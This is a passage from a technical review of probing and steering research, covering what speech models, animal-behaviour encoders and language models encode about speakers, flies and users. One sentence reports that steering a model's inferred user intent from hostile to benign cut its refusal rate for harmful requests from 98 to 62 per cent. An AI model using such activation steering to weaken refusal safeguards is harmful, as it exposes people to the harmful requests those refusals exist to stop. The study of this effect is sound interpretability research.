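Other recent studies mostly agree that speaker information is strongest in the first half of the network. *INSIDESSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) found that pitch and speaker identity were harder to read from deeper layers in several speech transformers. In two of them, HuBERT and WavLM, phones were easiest to read from layers 7 and 8 of 12. *INSPIRE* (2026) found that searches for a particular speaker worked best with lower to middle layers in larger versions of the same two models. *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026) reports that most voice characteristics correlated best with single directions in layers 1 to 10.

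There are exceptions. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) mainly predicted hidden states from known properties, but it also used ordinary probes. With these, it found that speaker identity became easier to read towards the later layers of a base speech model and harder to read in a version tuned for transcription.

The training objective explains part of this. A model can transcribe speech without information about who is speaking, so training for transcription does little to preserve that information. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) compared the same kinds of model before and after tuning for transcription. Sex and age became much less readable in later layers, but dialect remained readable. Tuning for speaker identification kept sex and age readable through the last layer but did not improve the scores for dialect.

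Even a small change to the training objective can affect what a probe can read from a model when the architecture and data stay the same. In *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in their targets, which were probabilities for 100 clusters of sounds. For one model in each pair, they kept the largest probability in place and shuffled the others among the remaining clusters. In all three pairs, the probe's phone accuracy was higher with the original targets, by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points. They did not test for speaker information.

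How researchers combine hidden states over time, called pooling, also affects how much speaker information each layer appears to contain. Averaging over a sentence cancels much of the variation between phones and leaves what is constant, so a late layer can appear to contain much more speaker information after pooling than it does frame by frame. Herron and colleagues found far more information about speakers in one-second averages than in single frames. For most properties, the first second was also more informative than the last, perhaps because their recordings were voice commands that began with the same phrase.

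Finally, a probe can understate or overstate the decline in speaker information across layers, depending on how hard its task is. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four speech models on 20 Mandarin speakers. Accuracy peaked at 97.5 to 99.8 per cent in layers 1 to 5 and was still 92 to 95 per cent at the last layer. With 98 speakers, accuracy for WavLM fell from about 97 per cent in the earliest layers to about 76 per cent in the last four. Twenty voices are so easy to tell apart that a probe can succeed even when the representation contains much less information about the speaker.

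Recognising known speakers is also a different task from recognising a group. Herron and colleagues' probes identified more than 1,000 known speakers almost perfectly but did much worse at classifying new people by age and dialect. Ordinary linear probes had memorised which group each training speaker belonged to, as the counting argument for flies predicts. The researchers therefore reduced the probe's input to five dimensions, which they trained to be useless for identifying individuals.

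### What layer-wise abstraction means

In these profiles, speaker identity is usually most readable at an earlier layer than phones are, even though a voice lasts longer than any phone. The profiles therefore do not support a general rule that later layers encode longer-lasting properties. The opposite rule may not hold for every network either, because writer identity appeared at the top of the downward stack in the 2016 handwriting model. However, that model had an unusual architecture, and its evidence came from maps instead of probes.

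A more defensible reading is that depth reflects how much processing a property needs before a linear probe can read it. The average spectrum of a sentence reveals much about the voice, so a few layers are enough. Phones need more layers because the same phone sounds different in different voices and next to different sounds. Dialect is the most informative case because it is as stable as a speaker's sex but shows mainly in how someone pronounces particular sounds. In Gemma, dialect became most readable at about the same depth as phones. Herron and colleagues also found little information about dialect in the earliest layers, where sex was already readable.

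If a network infers a fly's sex from body length, a probe should succeed in the first layer, as it does for sex in speech. If the network infers it from courtship, the probe should need later layers that combine movements over time, as it does for dialect. Probe accuracy that peaks in a late layer would only hint that the network uses courtship, because the late peak could also result from the training objective or from averaging out errors in the measurement of body length.

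## Separating an attribute from speed, size and pitch

Female flies are larger than males, so a network that only averages each fly's body length over time will have a hidden state that reveals sex. The same is true of a network that averages walking speed, if one sex walks faster, or pitch in human speech. Tests on held-out individuals and control tasks can't show whether a network has learned more than such an average, so researchers have to measure these low-level features and compare them with the hidden state.

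### When an average counts as a learned attribute

One can reasonably argue that a long-run average is a learned attribute. Nobody told the network to compute it, no single frame contains it accurately, and it describes the animal rather than what it is doing at one moment. In the example of the two types of fly, an ideal predictor needed only a count of left and right turns. Body size also differs between the sexes, so a network that tracks it has arguably learned something about sex.

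The argument against calling the average "sex" is that the network has learned the fly's length, and only the researcher has connected length with sex. Sorting flies by length alone would put an unusually large male among the females, and would fail altogether for a new strain whose males are as large as the old strain's females. The label also implies that the network has linked several signs of sex, such as size, courtship and wing use, when it may have tracked only one.

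One way to test this disagreement is to check whether different cues are interchangeable. An ideal observer combines evidence from length and courtship into a single belief about sex. If a network does the same, either kind of evidence should move its hidden state in the same direction. A researcher could fit a probe for sex to flies that differ in length but behave alike, then test it on flies of equal length that behave differently. The probe should work if the network has formed one belief and fail if it keeps a separate average for each cue. None of the animal studies described so far included this test.

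Computing an average does not require a neural network, so if simple averages predict an attribute as well as a trained network does, the probe score is not evidence that training was necessary.

### A baseline with no trained network

Chen (2026), in *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline*, compared seven networks trained without labels with a summary of the same tracked body points. The summary takes four steps:

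1. Move and rotate each body so that it is always in the same place and faces the same way, then record the positions and velocities of its points.
2. For groups of animals, add the distances to the two nearest others, the position and velocity of the nearest one, and how fast the two are approaching each other.
3. For each of these numbers, keep the current value and calculate the mean, the standard deviation and an eight-bin histogram over windows of 0.5, 2, 8 and 30 seconds, and over the whole clip if there is one.
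4. Use principal component analysis to reduce the result to the size that the benchmark allows for a network's output, which is 128 numbers for mice and 256 for flies.

Calculating the summary requires no labels, although Chen used training labels to choose between four versions of it. The same kind of linear classifier then took either the summary or a network's frozen outputs as input. The table compares the baseline with three of the networks. BAMS learns to predict histograms of future movement, hBehaveMAE reconstructs hidden parts of a recording, and HiDRA forecasts the paths of body points in pairs of mice. Each benchmark has its own score, and higher is better.

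| Benchmark | Labels | Baseline | hBehaveMAE | BAMS | HiDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse pairs | Three social behaviours | 79.7 | 75.9 | 56.6 | 83.2 |
| Mouse trios (MABe22) | Strain and lighting | 83.1 | 80.3 | not run | 75.8 |
| Fly groups (MABe22) | 50 tasks, mostly group traits | 52.4 | not run | 48.2 | cannot run |
| Simulated basketball player | Activities and movements | 66.0 | 64.7 | 57.3 | cannot run |
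| Human motion capture | 180 actions | 20.9 | 16.5 | 14.5 | cannot run |

The baseline beats hBehaveMAE by 2.8 points on the mouse trios (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 4.0), even though hBehaveMAE had also trained on the test clips. The fly result is less certain, because Chen took BAMS's score from an earlier publication and could not compare the two methods clip by clip. The interval for the baseline's score on the flies is 48.8 to 54.4.

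Only these two benchmarks test lasting attributes, and in both Chen left lengths in fixed units, so the baseline includes body size. For the mouse pairs, Chen instead divided distances by body length. The baseline's high score for strain could therefore come partly from size and, like the networks' scores, partly from recognising familiar mice.

For the sex of flies, the baseline scored 87.3 and a random submission scored 72.1. The baseline pools the measurements of all the flies in a dish, so it cannot tell males from females in a mixed group. Chen also tried 24 plain measurements per fly, including speed, turning, posture and leg reach. Without pooling across flies, a linear classifier using these measurements scored 97.6, close to the 98.2 of T-Perceiver, the transformer whose training included labels for some of the tasks. A high score for sex on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence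 that a network has learned anything beyond simple measurements.

### How much comes from averaging over time

Chen repeated the tests with only some of the windows. On the mouse trios, the values from a single frame scored 68.7, and adding the half-second and two-second windows raised the score only to 71.1. Windows of eight seconds or more scored 82.9 on their own, almost as high as the full baseline. Long averages evidently matter most for strain and lighting. On the fly tasks, a single frame already scored 49.3, and adding the short windows raised the score to 52.6.

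The windows also explain why hBehaveMAE scored below the baseline on the trios. When Chen calculated the same statistics from hBehaveMAE's output, its score rose from 80.3 to 83.1, level with the baseline. The network had encoded enough information about the mice, but its output for a single frame did not summarise enough of the clip. This explanation does not extend to the mouse pairs, where using the same statistics lowered hBehaveMAE's score.

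A linear classifier given one frame's output can't average over time, so the comparison favours methods whose output is already averaged. Chen therefore tried two more powerful classifiers. With a small nonlinear network, the baseline's lead on the trios shrank to 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and hBehaveMAE moved ahead by 3.7 points on the simulated basketball player. With a network that combined about a second of output on either side of each frame, BAMS rose from 56.6 to 83.4 on the mouse pairs, level with the baseline's 83.0. This suggests that much of the information BAMS seemed to lack was in its output but spread across frames.

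The result also depends on the number of labels. hBehaveMAE beat the baseline by 3.8 points on the trios when the classifier received 2 of every 70 labelled clips, but the baseline overtook it at about 8 of every 70. A network can therefore make an attribute easier to learn from a few examples even if simple statistics do better when labels are plentiful.

When a linear classifier was trained on all the labels, HiDRA was the only network to beat the baseline, and it did so only on mouse pairs, the kind of data it was built for. Its advantage there may come from its training objective, since forecasting seems to preserve more information about motion than reconstruction does. Linear regression recovered speeds, turning and other measures of motion from HiDRA's output with an average R² of 0.40, compared with at most 0.26 for the other networks and 0.45 for the baseline. However, HiDRA also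 differs from the other networks in its size, design and training data (9,008 videos). On strain and lighting, HiDRA trailed the baseline by 7.3 points.

### The 2026 fly forecaster

Eyjolfsdottir and Branson tested their transformer on the same 50 fly tasks, but their results can't be compared directly with Chen's. Their model had additional training data, their probes took 2,048 numbers per frame as input instead of 256, and neither study compared the transformer with Chen's baseline.

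The transformer's lead over earlier competition entries therefore does not show that it would beat simple measurements. It is most likely to do so on the six expert-labelled behaviours, where it far outscored those entries and the versions of Chen's baseline scored only 17 to 25, close to the random submission's 21. For sex, there is little room to improve on 97.6. A fair test would reduce the transformer's hidden state to 256 numbers, use the same classifier for both methods, and fit the baseline's scaling and principal components to the same additional recordings.

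Even a fair comparison between the network and the baseline would not show whether the network contains information the baseline lacks. Chen tested this on the mouse pairs by combining hBehaveMAE's output with a set of simple measurements, and found no improvement. However, the combination had to fit into 128 numbers, so adding the network's output left less room for the measurements. The labels also described behaviours rather than attributes.

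### What the hidden state adds

Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, avoids the problem of limited room by giving the probe both the low-level features B and the hidden state h in full. If the researcher scores it by log loss, its gain over a probe that sees only B estimates

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

where Y is the attribute and each H_V is the lowest average log loss within the probe family V. The result is the usable information about Y that the hidden state adds to the low-level features.

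In a hypothetical study of 1,000 flies, half are male. The researcher classes each fly as short or long using an accurate average of its length, and the hidden state contains a single signal that indicates whether the fly tends to court.

| Length | Courtship signal | Males | Females | Share male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 280 | 30 | 90% |
| Short | No | 120 | 70 | 63% |
| Long | Yes | 70 | 120 | 37% |
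| Long | No | 30 | 280 | 10% |

Before any measurement, the uncertainty about a fly's sex is 1 bit. Knowing the fly's length reduces it by 0.278 bits, knowing the courtship signal in the hidden state reduces it by 0.119, and knowing both reduces it by 0.355. The hidden state therefore adds 0.355 − 0.278 = 0.077 bits beyond length, which is its conditional gain. Subtracting the separate scores instead gives 0.119 − 0.278 = −0.159 bits, which wrongly suggests that the hidden state adds nothing. If the hidden state had contained only length, it would have scored 0.278 bits by itself, but its conditional gain would have been zero.

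Accuracy would not show this gain. Most short flies are male and most long ones female, whether or not they court, so the courtship signal changes only how confident the probe should be. Both probes would therefore classify 80 per cent of the flies correctly.

The test can mislead if the measurements in B are poor. Suppose the researcher uses length from a single frame, which puts one fly in ten in the wrong class, while the network averages many frames and gets every fly's length exactly right. A hidden state that contains only length would then add 0.105 bits, more than the real courtship signal added. B must therefore include averages over at least as long a period as the hidden state could cover, and Chen's windowed statistics would work well. It should also include obvious combinations, such as the ratio of wing length to body length, because a linear probe can't compute a ratio, so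 a ratio in the hidden state would look like information that B lacks.

Conditioning can also change conclusions about which layers hold information about an attribute. In RoBERTa, a transformer trained on text, ordinary comparisons suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already available from the word itself faded, while information inferred from context lasted into deeper layers. Conditioning made no difference for sentiment or for the names of people and places. If a probe for sex does worse in the later layers of a movement model, the reason might likewise be that those layers discard body length.

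A gain is easier to interpret if we know how large it could have been. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring a floor, which is the best score possible from the simple features, and a ceiling, which is the best possible from everything the network received. The useful quantity is then

share captured = (score from B and h together − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on transformers that learned to combine the results of several simulated studies. On a new kind of data, the conditional gain for one hidden quantity fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the gap between floor and ceiling also shrank, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the network still captured about 95 per cent of it. Similarly, a smaller gain for sex in a second recording might only mean that the flies courted less that day, not that the representation was worse. Nobody knows the ceiling for real animals, so researchers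 would have to estimate it with the best classifier they can train on the full recording.

Garg also re-examined published probes that identified a user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of a language model, Llama-2-Chat. The probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate, but a classifier that only counted short strings of text reached 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the scores could not show whether the model represents its users.

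### Matching and regressing out

A simpler approach is to choose males and females of the same length. In the invented study, the researcher could keep 100 flies from each combination of sex and length. Length would then be useless for identifying sex, but the courtship signal would still indicate the correct sex for 70 per cent of the flies. Matching requires no assumptions about how the hidden state depends on length.

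Matching discards 600 of the 1,000 flies. With the same proportions, a sample of 20 would shrink to eight, and if the lengths of the two sexes hardly overlap, there may be no flies to match. The matched flies are also atypical, because they include too many long males and short females. Measurement error would also leave some difference in size after matching. Part of any extreme measurement is error, so a male who measures as long as a typical female is probably a little shorter than that. Averaging length over many frames before matching would reduce this error.

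Regressing out the confound keeps every fly. The researcher predicts each hidden unit from length and keeps only what is left over:

h′ = h − (a + b · length)

where a and b are the regression coefficients. This can remove real signal. In the invented study, courtship does not depend on length among flies of the same sex. But males are both shorter and more likely to court, so a regression over all the flies finds that short flies court more, and subtracts part of the courtship signal. The share of the variance in sex that the signal explains falls from 16 to 7 per cent. If length separated the sexes perfectly, the subtraction would erase the entire average difference between males and females, whatever had caused it.

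One remedy is to estimate b, the slope of the hidden unit against length, from differences within each sex, using only the flies that train the probe. In the example this slope is zero, so the correction leaves the courtship signal unchanged, but it would reduce a hidden unit that only copied length to zero. The method still assumes that the hidden unit changes linearly with length, at the same rate in both sexes. Conditional probing is usually safer because it doesn't change the hidden state.

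Chen tried a regression of this kind on the mouse pairs, removing each mouse's position and heading from ten representations. The scores for recognising behaviour never improved, and fell by up to 3.9 points. Chen infers that the classifier had been using some of the information about position. Alternatively, the regression may also have removed information about behaviour, if mice tend to do particular things in particular places.

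### Predicting the hidden state from known features

All these methods ask how well a researcher can predict the attribute. Shen, Bentum and colleagues reverse the direction in *Beyond Decodability*. Their encoding probe uses linear regression to predict the hidden state from several sets of known features, then measures how much worse the prediction becomes without one of the sets. The error measure is the unexplained variance:

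UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

SS_res is the sum of squared errors, and SS_tot is the total squared variation of the hidden states around their mean. The contribution of a feature set A is

UV(all sets except A) − UV(all sets)

Since the other sets stay in the regression, only variation that they can't explain is attributed to set A. This also puts different properties on a common scale. Decoding doesn't, because its accuracies depend on the difficulty of each task, and identifying one speaker among hundreds differs in difficulty from identifying one phone among dozens.

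The researchers applied the method to about 230,000 frames of English audiobooks, using versions of the speech transformer wav2vec 2.0. Their acoustic set contained 25 measurements of the sound at each moment, including pitch, loudness and formants (the frequencies that the vocal tract amplifies). The phonetic set gave the probability of each phone, and the speaker set had one column per speaker. Two more sets described the words and grammar.

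In the model trained without labels, an ordinary probe identified speakers with 94.5 per cent balanced accuracy at its best layer and phones with 70.3 per cent. But in the encoding probe, omitting either the acoustic or the phonetic features increased the unexplained variance more than omitting the speaker did at every layer. A speaker can thus be easy to identify from a hidden state even if identity accounts for little of the state's variation.

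Tuning the model for transcription further reduced the speaker's contribution. In a version tuned to recognise speakers, the full set of features explained most of the variation in the last four layers, and removing the speaker features left almost all of it unexplained. The phonetic features contributed almost nothing in those layers, although an ordinary probe could still identify phones there.

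The speaker's contribution in the model trained without labels is modest and may reflect only the average sound of a voice. The acoustic measurements cover only 20 milliseconds, so the regression controls for a speaker's pitch at that moment but not for their usual pitch, which the speaker columns can supply. A linear classifier using these measurements identified 6.1 per cent of speakers correctly, against 0.4 per cent for always naming the most common one. Adding each speaker's average pitch and formants to the acoustic set would show how much identity contributes beyond these averages.

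The size of a feature set also affects its contribution. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word features from 100 dimensions to 25, the features kept only about 57 per cent of their original contribution. The speaker set has many more dimensions than the acoustic set, so its smaller contribution can't be due to having too few.

For flies, a researcher could fit one regression that predicts the hidden state from average speed, average length and sex, fit another without sex, and test both on new individuals. If sex and length were nearly interchangeable, omitting either one would have little effect because the other would provide almost the same information. Shen and colleagues guard against this by also omitting sets of predictors in pairs.

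### Sex and pitch in speech

People can change their pitch deliberately, which allows a test that would be hard to run on flies. *Speech After Gender* (2024) used recordings in which the same speakers varied their pitch and resonance, the quality of a voice that depends on the shape of the vocal tract. It reports that the gender predicted from two speaker-recognition networks became more feminine as pitch and resonance rose. The speakers had not changed, so the predictions followed the sound of the voice rather than a fixed property of the person. Pitch was not the only cue, and several combinations of pitch and resonance led to similar predictions.

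In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested which frequencies matter when a model translates English speech into Spanish, French or Italian. In these languages, a sentence such as "I have become a student" can require a masculine or feminine word for the speaker. The researchers masked parts of the recording and measured how the model's preference between the two forms changed. Masking up to a fifth of the most influential parts reversed the choice in 37 to 47 per cent of cases.

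In those cases, the most influential frequencies were between 350 and 2,500 hertz, where the first two formants lie, rather than in the pitch range of 80 to 350 hertz. The peaks were also higher for feminine forms than for masculine ones, as expected, since women's formants are generally higher than men's. But 99.9 per cent of the reversals also involved masking part of the pitch range, so Conti and colleagues do not rule out a role for pitch. *Hiding speaker's sex in speech using zero-evidence speaker representation* (2022), which describes a voice-disguising system, likewise predicts that changing pitch alone would leave a speaker's sex detectable.

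The networks in these experiments learned from labelled speakers or from translations. The evidence from models trained without labels is less direct. *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* found that the direction in which WavLM's sentence averages varied most was also the one most closely related to average pitch and gender. It was also related to the steadiness of the voice. Each test set had only ten speakers, so this analysis could hardly separate gender from pitch.

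Speech models trained without labels may use a speaker's average pitch to interpret the current sound. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) found that absolute pitch was always easiest to read from the first layer of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, with an R² of about 0.9 by the end of training. Pitch relative to the speaker's own norm was easiest to read from the middle layers. To represent relative pitch accurately, a model needs an estimate of what is normal for that speaker, which could come from a long-run average. However, a probe could also score fairly well on relative pitch by using absolute pitch alone.

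None of these studies measured how much better a probe predicts sex when it is given the representations of a model trained without labels as well as average pitch and formants. Pitch and formants both belong in the baseline. A longer vocal tract lowers the formants, so they are the nearest equivalent in speech to a fly's body length. A model that used formants instead of pitch would still be using a low-level feature. An improvement over this baseline would be better evidence that the model had learned habits of speech that differ between men and women, such as intonation or pronunciation.

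## Single units, directions and what happens when they are changed

Even if a probe can still predict an attribute after accounting for speed, size and pitch, the network may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state and see how the network's output changes. They can fix the value of one unit, add a vector to all the units, or erase the information a probe could use to predict the attribute.

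### A unit for the sentiment of a review

The best-known example of a single meaningful unit in a recurrent network comes from a model trained on product reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a single layer of 4,096 LSTM-type units to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. Training took about a month and used no ratings.

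Labels came in afterwards. The researchers ran labelled reviews through the frozen network, took its state at the end of each one, and fitted a linear probe with the penalty

λ Σ |w_j|

on its weights. A penalty on squared weights shrinks them all, but this one sets many of them to exactly zero, so the probe tends to rely on a few useful units. One unit stood out. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of film reviews from the website IMDB correctly as positive or negative, and a probe on all 4,096 units managed only 92.88 per cent.

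The researchers then had the network write reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced mostly complaints, with some praise mixed in. This is evidence that the network uses the unit, because nothing else in the network was changed. But the evidence is only a handful of printed samples, with no count of how often the sentiment came out as intended.

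Radford and colleagues offer two possible reasons why sentiment ended up in one unit. Sentiment helps to predict the words of a review, and an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which may favour storing a property in a single unit.

### What remains without the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much the sentiment unit matters to the classifier. They refitted the classifier using different sets of units from the published network. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent on four sets of reviews.

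| Units given to the classifier | Stanford film sentences | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 100 units at random, 1,000 times, and most of these sets classified the Stanford sentences more accurately than the sentiment unit did.

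Many weak signals can add up to a strong one. If a unit's values follow a normal distribution for each class, an accuracy of 88.5 per cent means the class averages are 2.4 standard deviations apart. A hundred independent units whose averages differ by only 0.24 standard deviations would together be just as accurate, although each alone would be right only 55 per cent of the time. Real units are not independent, but the calculation shows why a prominent unit need not hold most of the information.

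The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input but left it in the network. Their result refutes the suggestion that nearly all the sentiment information is in one number, but it doesn't show whether the network relies on that number when it generates text. They also retrained the network from scratch and again found a single dominant unit, so its appearance was not a fluke of one training run.

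A text's sentiment can change from sentence to sentence, but its author's identity and sex stay the same. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. The whole final state also depends heavily on recent words. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence, accuracy fell from 92 to 52 per cent. A classifier that used the state averaged over the sentence still scored 89 per cent.

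A recurrent network trained only to predict might likewise represent identity or sex in a single unit, even though nobody labelled either. This is less clear for a fly's sex, which may improve predictions far less than sentiment does. A researcher could also adapt the added-word test by appending one second of typical female movement to a male's recording. If the network has accumulated evidence about a lasting attribute, this brief addition should shift its estimate of sex only slightly.

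### Handwriting styles in groups of units

The closest evidence for a lasting property of a writer comes from *Neural Trajectory Analysis of Recurrent Neural Network In Handwriting Synthesis*, in which Charbonneau and Shouno studied whole layers of a network instead of single units. They started a network with Graves's three-layer design on real pen strokes from one of four writers, or on none. In each of these five conditions, it wrote three texts eight times each, for 120 samples in all. They then reduced each layer's 400 values to a smooth path through a space with a few dimensions.

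In all three layers, paths for different styles differed more than paths for the same style. Charbonneau and Shouno conclude that each style has its own subspace (a set of directions within the space of all 400 units) and that the letters are different movements within it. This would let a network keep the style constant while the pen moves.

The study used one sample of real strokes per writer, so it cannot separate a writer from the slant and letter size of that sample. Its method searches for patterns shared by many units, so it would not reveal a single unit that tracked style. The researchers also did not alter a subspace to see whether the style changed.

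If a property is spread over many units, a sparse autoencoder may help to isolate it. This is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum

h ≈ Σ a_i d_i

with a large stock of directions d_i, of which only a few have a non-zero amount a_i at any moment. Ideally each direction then stands for one thing even where the original units mix several. Researchers still need labels to learn that a given direction means "female". *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) adds that good measures of an autoencoder's quality are lacking, so researchers fall back on how accurately it reconstructs the hidden state and how few directions it uses. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, left the method out of their comparison because it cannot be aimed at a concept chosen in advance. Sparsity also suits properties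 that are usually absent. Every fly has a sex, so a direction for "female" would have to be active in about half of all recordings.

### Traits of users and authors in language models

Researchers now test changes to represented traits mainly in language models. These models first learn by predicting the next token of text. Developers then tune chat models on examples and ratings from people, so what a chat model encodes about a user may not come from prediction alone.

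*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces TalkTuner, a chatbot that displays what probes detect about the user and lets the user change it. TalkTuner runs on Llama-2-Chat with 13 billion weights. No suitable conversations with labelled users existed, so the researchers had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status.

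The researchers trained two sets of linear probes. The reading probes used the hidden state after an added sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and the control probes used the hidden state at the end of the user's own message. To steer the model, the researchers added a probe's weight vector to the hidden states of ten layers while the model wrote its answer. They steered it towards opposite values of a trait, then used GPT-4 to match the two answers to the two values. The table gives the percentage correct; guessing would score 50 on the steering test.

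| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes, accuracy | 98 | 94 | 96 | 97 |
| Control probes, accuracy | 96 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
| Reading probes, steering | 90 | 80 | 87 | 93 |
| Control probes, steering | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |

The probes that predicted each trait more accurately were less effective at steering it. This held for all four traits, though the differences were small with 30 questions per trait. For gender, the more accurate probe succeeded 24 times and the less accurate one 28 times. Some effects of steering were far from obvious. For example, the model offered direct flights when asked about travel to Hawaii, but said there were none after the researchers set the user's status to low.

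The reading scores alone are weak evidence that the model represents the user, because Garg found that a classifier that counts short strings of text does about as well. When Garg trained that classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 per cent, so part of what it had learned was the style of the model that played the user. The steering results are stronger evidence, since the added vectors did change the answers. But a vector learned from stereotyped conversations may push the model towards stereotyped vocabulary without changing any representation of the user.

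*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used 14,000 conversations built from templates to separate what users state about themselves from what their interests suggest. Some simulated users stated their age, gender, race or status, and others did not. The users then asked about neutral things, such as bread, or about things that people associate with a particular group. The researchers trained the probes only on the introductions, including those that stated none of these attributes, so the probes could not learn the stereotypes from their own training data.

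All three models tested kept stated traits in their hidden states over six further rounds, though one lost much of the information about age. Stereotyped interests also shifted the probes' readings when the user had not stated the trait, and for gender they sometimes overrode what the user had said. Adding the probe's weights to the hidden state moved the reading back towards the stated identity. A hidden state can therefore encode a trait the person does not have, and a test against the person's true sex would count this as an error by the probe.

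A model's hidden state can contain information that has no visible effect on its output. *It's How You Ask*, a 2026 study, tested prompts signed with men's or women's names. A linear probe identified the gender of the name with 72 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, but the names had no effect on the models' output. The wording of the prompts did affect the output, and probes identified that wording with 99 per cent accuracy.

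In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared conversations with and without a demographic cue in five models. They found an internal signal that correlated with the change in the models' recommendations, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal reduced the cue's influence, often more than instructing the model to ignore demographics did. Whether they could remove one trait and leave the others intact depended heavily on the model and the trait.

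The recent evidence on whether models learn an author's identity is behavioural. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether the language model Claude Opus 5.5 could identify who wrote each of 34 recent research papers. The model named a co-author more often from the full text than from the topic alone, so it did more than guess who works in the field. The difference may come from style or from details of content that a topic description leaves out. An experiment on outputs also cannot show where in the network the information is.

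### A vector trained to be written back

The usual way to find a steering vector is to average the hidden states for each group and subtract one average from the other. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, instead trained a representation for the purpose. One copy of a language model reads a conversation, and a linear map A compresses its hidden state h to 128 numbers. A second copy does not see the conversation. It receives only a multiple-choice question about the user, and a map B adds the 128 numbers to its hidden state h′:

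v = A·h, then h′ + B·v

Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's answers match those the model gives when the conversation is in its input. The target is what the model infers about the user, so training doesn't require knowing who the user really is.

The researchers then took the difference between the average v for, for example, users the model classified as male and those it classified as female, and added it through B. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78 per cent of answers to the intended value. Adding the ordinary difference of hidden states changed 21 per cent, and adding a random vector of the same length changed 13 per cent. In a second model, Qwen3-8B, random vectors changed 27 per cent, so steering results can be misleading without this control.

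The test favours the trained vector because it uses the same kind of question used to train it. Steering one trait also changed an average of 37 per cent of the answers about the other traits. The effect on behaviour was more specific. Moving the user's apparent intent from hostile to benign cut the model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 98 to 62 per cent, while changing the user's apparent gender had little more effect than random vectors did.

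Holmov and colleagues also checked whether probes trained on stated traits work in ordinary conversations. The probes scored an F1 of 0.99 when users stated the trait and 0.43 when the model had to infer it. The direction that marks "this user said she is a woman" is evidently a poor guide to whatever the model uses when the user hasn't said so. Flies don't state their traits, but a probe fitted to one obvious cue, such as wing extension, may likewise be a poor probe for sex when that cue is absent.

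### Why a good reader can be a poor lever

Two hidden units are enough to show why reading and steering can need different directions. Let s be +1 for a male fly and −1 for a female, and let v be the fly's speed, which we assume has the same average in both sexes. Suppose that

h₁ = s + v and h₂ = v

The difference h₁ − h₂ equals s exactly, so the best probe has weights of +1 and −1. But the average male differs from the average female only in h₁. Adding the probe's weight vector to a hidden state would raise h₁ and lower h₂, so the rest of the network would receive the state of a fly that is more male and also slower. Adding the difference between the male and female averages would change only h₁.

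Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this effect in three language models with a family of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ describes how the hidden units vary together within a class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction suited to reading, and a very large one gives Δμ itself. To compare directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of each until it altered the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, steering worked best closer to Δμ than reading did. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result for sex or identity remains untested.

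Steering can also succeed without removing the original attribute. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) changed the gender encoded in hidden states of Llama-2-7B, then measured how often words for the new gender became more probable than words for the old one and how well a newly trained probe could still identify the original gender.

| Method | New gender preferred | Original gender identified |
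|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 78.1% |
| Adding a steering vector | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| The paper's nonlinear method | 99.2% | 63.3% |

After ordinary steering, the original gender was easier to read from the hidden states than before, possibly because the steering overshot. Suppose each group's states follow a normal distribution along one direction, and steering moves each group towards the other by twice the distance between their averages. The groups then swap sides and end up three times as far apart as before, which would raise a new probe's accuracy from 78 to about 99 per cent. The output would look convincingly steered, but the hidden states would be unlike those of either group.

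### Erasing an attribute step by step

Erasure asks what a network loses when an attribute is no longer available. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020, works as follows:

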